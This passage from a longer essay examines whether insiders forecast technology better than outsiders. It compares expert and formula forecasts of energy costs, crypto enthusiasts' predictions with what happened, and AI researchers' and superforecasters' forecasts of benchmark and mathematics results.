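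Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared experts with simple formulas in a 2021 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected forecasts that experts had made for several energy technologies and checked them against costs in 2019. They then did the same for forecasts from formulas that used only the data available at the time. One type of formula, often called Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a constant percentage every time total production doubles:

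Cost now = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

Here r is the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles, and d is the number of doublings. If r is 20%, two doublings reduce a cost of 100 to 64, and four reduce it to 41.

The formulas did better than the experts overall, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology. A formula of this kind is a simple outside view, which uses no knowledge of turbine blades or silicon and can't be biased by hopes of funding. Its better performance suggests that the specialists' detailed knowledge was misleading them, or at least wasn't adding much. The formulas' underestimates suggest that something else had changed, and Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was the spread of policies and market forces that favoured these technologies.

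Wright's law shows how that could happen. Suppose an engineer knows that each doubling of production reduces a technology's cost by 20%. She expects two doublings over the next decade, so she forecasts that the cost will fall from 100 to 64. Governments then subsidise the technology more generously than she expected, production doubles four times, and the cost falls to 41. She was right about the rate of cost reduction, but her mistake about adoption led to a mistake about capability, and her cost forecast was more than 50% too high. This engineer was too pessimistic about adoption, whereas Tichy thought specialists in the Delphi surveys were too optimistic about it.

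Specialists also differ in how sure they are. Gregory Nemet, Laura Diaz Anadon and Elena Verdolini put 16 surveys on a common scale for a 2017 paper in *Risk Analysis*. In these surveys, 169 experts estimated what nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture and two kinds of bioenergy would cost in 2030, giving a range as well as a central figure. Experts in private companies generally gave narrower ranges than academics and public officials did, which means they were more confident. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases than those who answered online or by post.

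The result for private companies resembles Tichy's finding about business experts, although a narrow range shows confidence rather than optimism. The forecasts are for 2030, so it's too early to tell whether the company experts' narrower ranges came from better information or from overconfidence. Wind costs moved far from the central estimate in only five years, which is a reason to suspect overconfidence.

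### Rutherford and Wright

The best-known mistakes by insiders were also too pessimistic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". (*The Times* printed the remark as reported speech, so books word the rest of the sentence differently.) In December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

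Wilbur Wright misjudged his own invention. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew in 1903, and Wright said he had avoided making predictions ever since. The exact number is doubtful, because he was recalling a private conversation from seven years earlier and Orville's authorised biography gives the figure as a thousand years.

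Both men had reasons for their pessimism. Rutherford was talking about the method of the time, firing particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released, and he was right that it would never run a power station. The Chicago reactor used a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others, and nobody had published that idea when Rutherford spoke. Like the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling, his remark was a judgment about one method, which can be correct and still be a poor guide to whether another method will work. Wright had just spent a discouraging season testing a glider that produced about a third of the lift he had calculated. Disappointed insiders, like optimistic ones, can pay too much attention to the details of their own projects.

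*Overconfident Pessimism*, an online essay, argues that scientists often make a related mistake when they say a technology must be far away. Nuclear fusion and AI feel distant because they feel abstract and unknown. But someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should widen their estimate to include both earlier and later dates. The essay points out that a scientist can't consistently say that technology is too hard to predict and that a particular technology won't arrive for at least 50 years. This is a good reason to distrust confident pessimism, but it doesn't show how often the pessimists are wrong.

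We can't judge specialists' accuracy from famous quotations either, because people collect them for being wrong. Suppose that 1,000 eminent scientists each say that some invention won't arrive in their lifetime, and 970 are right. If the 30 wrong predictions end up in books and the rest are forgotten, a reader of those books would conclude that eminent pessimists are always wrong. To estimate how often specialists err, a researcher has to choose the forecasts before knowing how they turned out, as Brandes did by taking his from an official programme.

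Such collections also overrepresent pessimistic errors. A first flight or a first reactor proves pessimists wrong on a known date, and somebody can look up what they were saying the week before. Optimistic errors, such as predicting fusion power too soon, are easier to forget because there is usually no event to mark them. The familiar quotations would therefore lean towards pessimism even if specialists erred equally often in both directions.

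### Why the errors point in different directions

The studies that checked forecasts against outcomes disagree about which way specialists err, but they asked about different things.

| What specialists forecast | Evidence | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| When a list of new developments would be realised | Brandes, Britain, 1994–2006 | Much too early |
| The cost of wind power | Wiser and colleagues, 2015–2020 | Too pessimistic |
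| The cost of several energy technologies | Meng and colleagues, up to 2019 | Mostly too pessimistic |

Failing to foresee some developments can make experts too pessimistic about a trend and too optimistic about an invention. Wind turbines, for example, were already a working product in 2015. Their cost depends on hundreds of small improvements to blades, factories, shipping and loans, and if one fails the others still count. An expert who adds up the improvements she knows about will tend to forecast too small a fall in cost, because she can't include the ones nobody has thought of yet. A new invention is more like a battery that needs five advances, where a single failure delays everything. Anything the expert hasn't thought of is then more likely to be an obstacle, so the date she predicts will tend to be too early.

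This is an inference from a few studies, none of which tested it. Rutherford and Wright don't fit it neatly, since both were too pessimistic about inventions. But they were stuck on a method that wasn't working, whereas the British experts were estimating when developments that a panel had considered worth listing would happen. Experts may underestimate how long a development will take if they can see a way to achieve it, and wrongly conclude that it can't be done if they can't see one.

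The evidence for a difference between technical and organisational change is weaker. Tichy found that the link between knowledge and optimism was strongest for organisational innovations, but he had no data on outcomes, so he couldn't show that the optimists were wrong. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because an engineer can test a new alloy in her own laboratory, while a reform of adult education needs ministries, employers and unions to agree, and she has no special knowledge of any of them. This kind of ignorance doesn't always make people too hopeful, since energy experts seem to have underestimated what governments and markets would do.

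The choice of technologies may also exaggerate the contrast. Foresight panels list technologies that look promising but don't exist yet, and many never will. Researchers study the cost of wind and solar power partly because both became successful. By contrast, Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French nuclear reactors had become more expensive to build as France built more of them, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. An expert who forecast in 1975 that their cost would fall steadily would have been extending what looked like an ordinary trend.

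## What did people inside crypto predict, and what happened?

Cryptocurrency is a more recent test of insiders' judgment than foresight panels or wind turbines. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, began in 2009, so many of its supporters' predictions can already be checked. Unlike wind engineers, many crypto insiders own the asset whose future they are predicting.

### What a blockchain was meant to replace

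A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep at the same time. When someone sends a coin, computers on the network check the payment and add it to a new block of entries. Cryptography ties each block to the one before it, so it is very hard to alter an old entry without anyone noticing. Princeton University's *Researchers link realism to blockchain's promise* (2018) explains that Bitcoin users, unlike bank customers, don't have to trust any single institution to keep the record.

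Supporters thought the same idea could replace much more than banks. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. Some people expected these programs to take over the work of lawyers, and others planned social networks whose users would keep their own data. NEXT Insights' *We were wrong about blockchain. We're making the same mistake with AI*, in which a conference's writers look back at their early enthusiasm, quotes a 2018 speech by Joseph Lubin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts. Lubin said the technology should "disempower intermediaries".

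Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, accepts that Bitcoin's transaction history is very hard to rewrite, but argues in Rational Reminder's *Understanding Crypto 7*, a 2022 interview, that almost no honest person needs a ledger like this. If people can join a network without showing who they are, one person can pretend to be thousands and outvote everyone else. Bitcoin prevents this by making participants use large amounts of electricity to get a say. Weaver would instead give ten named organisations a $50 computer each and let any six of them settle a dispute. This would use about as much power as a few old light bulbs. But named organisations would have to obey money-laundering laws, and he thinks the main thing Bitcoin offers is a way to avoid those laws.

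So Weaver and Lubin disagree more about how many people want a payment system with nobody in charge than about what a blockchain can do. Being good at cryptography doesn't make a person good at judging that demand.

### Two insiders who stopped believing

Arvind Narayanan, the critic of overconfident AI researchers, was once an insider in crypto. In 2014, he started teaching one of the first university courses on blockchains. According to 20VC's *Arvind Narayanan* (2024), more than 150 courses have used the textbook he led, and his online course has had over 700,000 learners. Narayanan lists 13 publications on the subject between 2014 and 2022 in *Bitcoin, Cryptocurrencies, and Blockchains*.

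He has said he was there because he believed in decentralisation, not for the money, and that he was disillusioned by about 2018. His public comments at the time were milder. In December 2018 he told Princeton University he expected "a story of gradual integration, rather than a story of a revolution". His colleague Ed Felten said the field was still looking for its major application, and complained of "an extraordinary amount of snake oil".

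Narayanan's research had given him reasons for doubt. In 2015 he and four colleagues studied Namecoin, a blockchain that was supposed to replace the central registries of website names. They found that only 28 of roughly 120,000 registered names had real content and didn't belong to squatters. His group's later analysis of Bitcoin's ledger suggested that a coin changed hands about 1.4 times a month, less often than people had assumed, so owners were probably treating it more as an investment than as money. These results may not be what changed his mind, but they show that being an insider gave him access to discouraging as well as encouraging evidence, as the knowledge explanation would lead us to expect.

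He seems to have entered the field with both hopes and doubts, rather than as a believer who later became a sceptic. In 2012, before any of this work, he had co-written a paper about why decentralised alternatives to the big social networks kept failing. He could also leave the field without losing his job, since a professor who loses faith in one subject can study another.

Mike Hearn, who had left Google to work on Bitcoin's software, announced in January 2016 that the experiment had failed. He said he had sold all his coins and that the long-term trend in the price "should probably be downwards". A handful of companies controlled most of the network's computing power, and the network was almost full because its developers couldn't agree to let it handle more than a few payments a second. That dispute was serious enough that Narayanan, in *Lessons for Bitcoin from the 150-year History of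 Decentralization*, told a Bitcoin audience in 2016 that "we're at a crisis for the community".

Six years later Weaver still put Bitcoin's capacity at three to seven payments a second for the whole world. Hearn had identified a real obstacle to using Bitcoin as everyday money. But a bitcoin cost about $430 when he wrote, and more than 100 times as much in December 2026, so his view of the price was about as wrong as a view can be. (He was also working for R3, a company that built ledgers for banks, so he had a stake in a competing approach.)

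### What technology executives expected by 2025

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when 21 "tipping points" would arrive. Its report, *Deep Shift* (2015), records 816 responses. One tipping point was blockchains storing 10% of global gross domestic product (GDP), which 57.9% of respondents expected by 2025. The average expected date was 2027, but that average excludes everyone who answered "never", so it is earlier than the group as a whole expected.

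The forecast is hard to score because GDP measures what the world produces in a year, while a blockchain records what people own. The Forum itself compared the value of all bitcoins, which it put at around $20 billion, with world GDP and got 0.025%. At about $250 a coin, the value was closer to $3.5 billion. Even starting from the Forum's higher figure, the share would have had to grow 82% a year to reach 10% within ten years.

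The prediction failed by the Forum's own measure. When crypto prices peaked in October 2025, all cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion, less than 4% of world GDP. On 6 December 2026 they were worth $1.71 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). That is about 1.4% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. But someone who told the Forum in 2015 that crypto would soon be worthless was also badly wrong, because its value had grown several hundredfold.

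Most of these respondents worked in software and telecommunications rather than crypto, so they were at best experts in a neighbouring field. Their confidence in this tipping point ranked 20th out of 21, ahead only of an AI machine on a company's board of directors.

| Forecast for 2025 | Share who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | No |
| Driverless cars equal 10% of all cars on US roads | 78% | Nowhere near |
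| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | No |
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 73% | Arguably, in 2018 |
| 10% of world GDP on blockchains | 58% | Under 4% at the peak |

The respondents overestimated the speed of change in many technologies, much as the British foresight panels had. They don't seem to have misjudged crypto more than driverless cars. Their doubts about blockchains were reasonable, but they ranked driverless cars 20 points higher, which showed little ability to tell which predictions would come true.

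On a generous reading, the respondents who expected the tax milestone by 2025 were right. In November 2018 Ohio began letting businesses pay their taxes in bitcoin, though a payment company converted the coins into dollars before the state received them. Fewer than ten businesses used the service and Ohio closed it within a year, so the milestone was not a sign of wide adoption.

### Two systems that large companies gave up

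Maersk, the shipping company, and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018. They wanted shippers, ports and customs offices to share one blockchain record of each container instead of sending paper documents. In 2019 two more of the largest shipping lines agreed to join, and the partners expected the platform to cover nearly half of the world's container cargo. In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced they were closing it. Rotem Hershko of Maersk said they had built a viable platform but had not achieved the necessary cooperation across the industry.

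By that account, the claim about what the technology could do was right, but the claim about its adoption was wrong. Rolf Habben Jansen, who ran the rival shipping line Hapag-Lloyd, had said in 2018 that the technology could be good, but that competitors wouldn't want an industry platform controlled by Maersk and IBM. A blockchain is supposed to let people share a record without trusting whoever runs it, but the shipping lines were being asked to trust a competitor. As a rival, Habben Jansen had a motive to criticize the platform, and his own company joined the following year, but he had identified a business obstacle that had little to do with the software.

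In 2016 the Australian stock exchange, ASX, chose an American start-up, Digital Asset, to develop a blockchain-based replacement for the system that records who owns which shares, and bought a stake in the company. ASX planned to have the new system running by early 2021, then postponed it several times. In November 2022, after an outside review found serious problems with the design, ASX stopped the project and wrote off about A$250 million. The following year it said the replacement would use more conventional technology.

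Maersk knew shipping and ASX knew share trading, which makes them application experts, yet both were too hopeful. Knowing the work therefore doesn't always make people more realistic. But both companies had also invested in their projects, so they were insiders too by the definitions used here. Habben Jansen knew the work just as well but at first owned no part of the platform.

These two cases are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail. A better sample comes from John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who in 2018 searched the internet for uses of blockchains in international development. They found 43, many with impressive claims, such as a 90% cut in running costs. They could find no evidence that any of the 43 had achieved the results its promoters described. When they asked blockchain firms for data, none would share any.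 Some of the projects may have worked anyway, but a firm with good results would usually want to publish them, so it is a bad sign that every firm refused.

### The letters to Congress

On 1 June 2022, 26 computer scientists and technologists wrote to leaders of the US Congress, urging them to resist the crypto industry's pressure for friendly rules. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the software engineer Grady Booch. They called blockchain technology "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that it was poorly suited to nearly every use that its promoters said would benefit the public. Well over a thousand people later added their names.

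The signatories were mostly experts in neighbouring fields, whose views an outsider might want to hear. But the number of signatures is weak evidence, because people who think crypto is harmless or mildly useful don't organise letters to Congress. The number of believers in a field is weak evidence for the same reason, self-selection.

Six days later, 21 human rights activists from 20 countries sent Congress a letter defending crypto. They wrote that Bitcoin and stablecoins, which are coins designed to keep a steady value, had helped people in countries such as Afghanistan, Cuba and Venezuela when the local currency collapsed or the government controlled the banks. They thought critics with dollars and safe bank accounts didn't understand what it was like to live without them.

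Weaver answers that people with unstable money already use foreign banknotes, and that Kenya built M-Pesa, a mobile phone payment system, without a blockchain. There is some evidence from El Salvador, which made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and gave citizens $30 each to download an official payment app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households there and found that most people who downloaded the app stopped using it once they had spent the bonus. However, El Salvador's everyday currency is the US dollar, so Salvadorans had no collapsing currency to escape. The experiment is evidence against Bitcoin as everyday money, but weak evidence about its value to an Afghan whose bank has closed.

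Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who helped invent the cryptocurrency Zcash, gave a more technical response. He agreed that Bitcoin wasted energy and handled too few payments, but argued that these were faults in Bitcoin's design, not in blockchains generally. For example, a network could give votes to people who put up coins as a deposit instead of to people who burn electricity. Schneier replied that he agreed with almost all of this, but objected that Green had shown how to fix blockchains without showing what anyone needed them for.

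Green soon turned out to be right about energy. Weaver had joked that crypto's solutions were always six months away, and that Ethereum had been promising to stop burning electricity "since day one". Ethereum made the change in September 2022, years later than its developers had first hoped, and its energy use fell by more than 99%. Schneier's question about need remained open, but the critics had been too dismissive of what the engineers could build, as Narayanan and Kapoor were later with AI.

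### Does belief lead to buying, or buying to belief?

In a 2023 working paper, the economists Michael Weber, Bernardo Candia, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reported on large surveys of American households. People who owned crypto expected much higher returns from it than people who didn't, and thought it less risky. A survey alone can't show whether owners bought because they were optimistic or became optimistic after buying.

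The economists also ran an experiment in which they told some respondents, chosen at random, how crypto had performed in the past. People who learned of high past returns became more interested in buying it. This is direct evidence that optimism can draw people to crypto, as the reverse-causation explanation holds, but it doesn't rule out that buying also changes their beliefs. To test that, researchers would have to give coins to people chosen at random and compare their forecasts with those of people who got none.

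Rising prices attract people in real markets as well as in experiments. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied downloads of crypto trading apps in 95 countries between 2015 and 2022. New users arrived mostly after the price of Bitcoin had risen. The owners at a peak therefore include many people attracted by the rise. After a crash, the doubters sell, leaving the most convinced. An outsider who asks owners what they think will get different answers in different years, even if no owner has changed their mind.

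People can buy a coin without expecting it to succeed. In January 2009 Hal Finney, the first person to receive a bitcoin payment, calculated that a coin might be worth $10 million if Bitcoin became the world's main payment system. Coins then cost a few cents of computing time to make, so he suggested that they might be a good bet even if success was very unlikely. Suppose a buyer sees a 5% chance that a coin will rise a hundredfold and a 95% chance that it will become worthless. On average, she expects to get back five times her money. She would count as an insider in a survey of owners, even though she thinks the coin will almost certainly fail.

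But once she owns the coin, her interests change. A bitcoin pays no interest or dividend, so the only way to profit is to sell it to someone who will pay more. Weaver points out that people don't go around telling strangers to buy Apple shares, but that owners of crypto do this all the time, "consciously or unconsciously". An Apple shareholder has a claim on Apple's profits, whatever strangers think of the shares. Someone with a million tokens worth $1 each gains $50,000 if her speech lifts the price by 5%, even if no one ever uses the network. She has far more reason to persuade herself than the tournament debaters had.

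As an owner, she also gets worse feedback than Google's traders did. The price she can check every minute mostly reflects what other buyers expect, and many of them are watching it too. A rise still feels like proof that she understood the technology. But if she predicted that people would pay rent in bitcoin by 2020, she can't learn from a good year in the market whether she was right.

None of this explains Narayanan, who by his own account wasn't there for the money. Nor does it mean that holders are insincere.

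### What has worked since

Chris Dixon makes one of the fullest cases for crypto. He is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he raised a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022, according to 20VC. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025), he argues that the early internet belonged to its users, but that companies such as YouTube won because they could afford to subsidise users, for instance by hosting their videos for free. A few companies now carry most of the traffic and keep a large share of the money that passes through them. A blockchain could also subsidise users, because its software can hold and spend money, but without a company taking up to half the revenue.

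Dixon compares blockchains to Linux, the free operating system. In the 1990s it was a disorganised project run through a mailing list, and it now runs most of the world's servers. He thinks it succeeded because anyone could reuse the parts that others had written. On this view, we can't infer much from a messy decade about how a technology will end up. That's a fair point, since deep learning also took a long time to succeed.

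Tyler Cowen, the economist interviewing Dixon, said that nobody had urged him to try a new decentralised service in at least five years. Dixon conceded that blockchains were succeeding "mostly in financial applications" and that the contest over social networks might be over. His main example was stablecoins. The issuer of a dollar stablecoin promises to exchange each coin for a dollar and keeps reserves to do so. Companies can use the coins to pay foreign invoices quickly. Dixon said that some networks could now complete a transfer in about one second for about one penny, a target the industry had set long before.

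Dixon's most persuasive example was Stripe, a payments company. Its founders had tried crypto ten years earlier and given up on it, but they later bought a stablecoin company and compared stablecoins to a room-temperature superconductor, a material physicists have long hoped to find. Someone who returns to a technology after giving up on it is better evidence of its promise than someone who never doubted it. But Stripe already had a stablecoin business to promote when its founders made that comparison, and 20VC lists Stripe among Dixon's early investments, so the founders are less independent judges than they first appear.

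Dixon also cited a Visa dashboard that showed $3.5 trillion of stablecoin transactions in a month. At that rate, a year's transactions would exceed a third of world GDP. But this is weak evidence that the Forum's respondents were right, because the total counts every transfer, including those that trading programs make among themselves. When Visa and a data company filtered the figures for April 2024, only $149 billion of about $2.2 trillion, or 7%, looked like ordinary payments.

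The amount of money in stablecoins, a more sober measure, was about $300 billion at the end of 2025, or less than 2% of the deposits in American commercial banks. That is small compared with the predictions of 2015, but far too large to dismiss stablecoins as useless.

The law also changed in Dixon's favor. In March 2025 he hoped the House of Representatives would vote on a stablecoin bill within six weeks. The vote came after 16, and in July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to hold full reserves. Dixon was right that the bill would pass, though it took longer than he had hoped.

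Large financial firms have entered crypto as well. In January 2024, US regulators approved funds that hold bitcoin, so investors can now invest in it through an ordinary brokerage account. NEXT Insights reports that BlackRock, JPMorgan and Franklin Templeton manage money market funds and other assets that move across blockchains. Automated lending and prediction markets have survived too. NEXT Insights argues that these uses all automate the mechanical part of a transaction, where one payment triggers another, without changing the legal system.

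These uses are evidence against Weaver's view that crypto is good for little besides crime and speculation, but they give little support to Lubin's hope of disempowering intermediaries. A company issues each of the main stablecoins and keeps the reserves, so holders have to trust it much as they would trust a bank. BlackRock is itself one of the world's largest intermediaries. The insiders were right that somebody would find the ledger useful, but in finance, at least, many of its users turned out to be the institutions the insiders had hoped to replace.

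People at Andreessen Horowitz describe this as a change of focus. On the firm's podcast, The a16z Show, Dixon's colleague Eddy Lazzarin said, "Things that we believed were possible have not become impossible." That is true, but it would be true of almost any prediction without a date. The 20VC episode with Dixon opens with a similar remark, that every technology movement that excited a lot of very smart people has eventually worked. Critics can't point to a failure, because "eventually" sets no date by which a movement must have worked.

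Whether crypto is still early depends on which technology you compare it to. Bitcoin was nearly 18 years old in December 2026. When the World Wide Web was that age, about a quarter of the world's people were online, and they had found uses for it beyond speculating on it. But when deep learning was that age, most of the field thought it looked like a dead end.

### Being right about the price

The investor Tim Draper, who bought almost 30,000 bitcoins at a government auction in 2014, predicted that year that the price would reach $10,000 within three years. It did so in November 2017, about two months late. In 2018 he predicted $250,000 by 2022, but bitcoin ended that year at under $17,000 and has never reached his figure. He had the same stake both times, and presumably the same understanding of the technology, but his second forecast was far less accurate.

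A cryptocurrency's price can rise without its use growing, and its use can grow without its price rising. A person who decided in December 2018 that blockchains weren't going to transform society, as Narayanan roughly did, had good reasons, and later events have mostly supported him. A bitcoin then cost about $3,800. On 6 December 2026 it cost $46,506, according to EconoTimes, so a believer who held on to her coins would have made 12 times her money. She may feel that events have proved her right, but she was right only about the price, not about the transformation.

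People who correctly predict that a price will rise can still lose money. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that around three-quarters of the app users they studied had probably lost money on Bitcoin, although its price had risen enormously since 2015. Most had started buying when the price was already high. Bitcoin bought at the peak of about $126,000 in October 2025 had lost 63% of its value by 6 December 2026.

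The price fell from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December, according to Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) links the drop on 3 December to a warning from US security agencies, which had urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies and other services. Investors withdrew $715.6 million from American funds that hold bitcoin that same day, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's Market Value Falls to $1.002 Trillion in No. 19 Global Ranking* (2026).

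The fall doesn't prove that critics were right about use, any more than the 2025 peak proved that believers were. An importer can pay a supplier in dollar stablecoins whether a bitcoin costs $40,000 or $120,000. The encryption warning is more serious, because a ledger would be useless to everyone if an attacker could forge its signatures. How soon that might happen and whether developers can replace the encryption in time are questions about capability, which a cryptographer with no coins is better placed to answer than someone who has held bitcoin since 2013 and seen it recover from every crash so far.

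## How accurate have people inside AI been?

In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 63 people who worked in or around AI when computers would match an adult human. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists their answers.

| Years until human-level AI | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The 17 who said 20 years or less were wrong. The 26 who said more than 50 were right, because 2023 passed without human-level AI, at least by most definitions. The middle answer was 50 years, so if Hassabis's current estimate is roughly right, the typical expert of 1973 was only five or six years too early. (The options were coarse, and someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to pick 20 or 50.)

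Sotala noticed that experts who chose to publish predictions were much more hopeful than the people Michie polled. He admits that one poll is weak evidence, but a similar gap has appeared in the 2020s. Insiders' best-known public forecasts have often been too early, while the dates researchers gave in surveys have often been too late.

Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong found little difference in accuracy between experts and non-experts who predicted when human-level AI would arrive. This is only weak evidence against the idea that insiders' knowledge makes them better judges, because human-level AI hadn't arrived and only predictions whose dates had passed could be shown wrong. Shorter-range forecasts are a better test.

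### What researchers expected in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave 20 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years.

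Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So on average they were neither too hopeful nor too gloomy.

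The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would have scored about as well, although nobody knew that figure in 2016. Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and about 70% of the total error comes from six tasks that AI achieved although he had put them at 10%. They include transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. AI had not achieved four of the seven tasks he put at 50%: playing three kinds of video game, and folding laundry. The researchers expected too little progress in language and coding, and too much in video games and folding laundry.

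In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same forecasts a little differently and also found no overall bias, with six dates too early and six too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time nine of the tasks turned out to be possible earlier than the researchers expected, and none later. Some were already possible when the researchers answered. They expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, by Alexander's count, could do five more, which the researchers had thought were between four and ten years away.

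Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. People who haven't thought hard about a question may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something difficult but not impossible, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. Their forecast will be right if they happen to be asked six years before the event. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if everyone had kept giving the same number of years.

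AI researchers didn't know what AI could already do, perhaps because they specialize. Someone who works on robot arms has no particular reason to follow AI research on poker. She counts as an insider under the definition used here, but she may have known little more about most of these tasks than a newspaper reader. The knowledge explanation is therefore more plausible for a person's own area of the field than for AI as a whole.

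After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers brought forward their forecast of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues found that the date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but was 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the 32 individual tasks, however, the average date moved by only one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

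The wording of a question could affect forecasts even more than a year of news. In 2023, the researchers' answer was 17 years away when they gave a date for a 50% chance, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. They put the date at 2116 when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. Forecasts that depend so much on wording are not the settled views of people with private evidence, and an outsider shouldn't treat 2047 as such a view.

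The 2023 forecasts of AI's capability in mathematics have already failed. The researchers surveyed, who had published in leading AI venues, thought it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top journals, and 27 years before it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof found with AI's help settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. The first forecast was at least 19 years too late and the second about 24.

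### AI specialists and superforecasters

Showing whether outsiders would have done better than researchers requires both groups to answer the same questions in advance, as they did in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute had 169 specialists and superforecasters make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and encouraged them to try to persuade one another.

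The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on the tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

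| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists' forecasts were closer to the outcome than superforecasters' in all four cases, but neither group did well. If we treat each figure as a yes-or-no forecast, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the score from always saying 50%. The four results also came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

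The specialists may have done better because they were more optimistic in general, rather than better informed, at a time when optimistic forecasts happened to be right. They gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, and the two groups ranked the results in nearly the same order. Since all four results occurred, we can't use them to tell whether specialists were better at distinguishing likely results from unlikely ones.

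Specialists in the tournament also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did. Their optimism made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon removal. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

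The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend, much as experts' forecasts of energy costs had been less accurate than Wright's law.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark a year later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no predictions from them to test this.

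Steinhardt then forecast a range of possible scores for mid-2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. This suggests that a specialist who grades past forecasts can learn from the errors, although two results from one unusually careful professor are weak evidence about specialists in general.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. But Steinhardt's evidence for this was the 2022 tournament, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

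### Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

Experts on the LEAP panel still underestimated AI progress in late 2025, when fast progress was no longer a surprise. In August and September 2025, they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert's estimate was 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues, and 20% by 2030, according to Bazir, who summarised the results for an AI news site.

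The Riemann hypothesis was proved about 14 months later. That alone doesn't discredit a 20% forecast, since a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. But if the experts had spread that 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have put the chance of a proof that soon at less than 5%.

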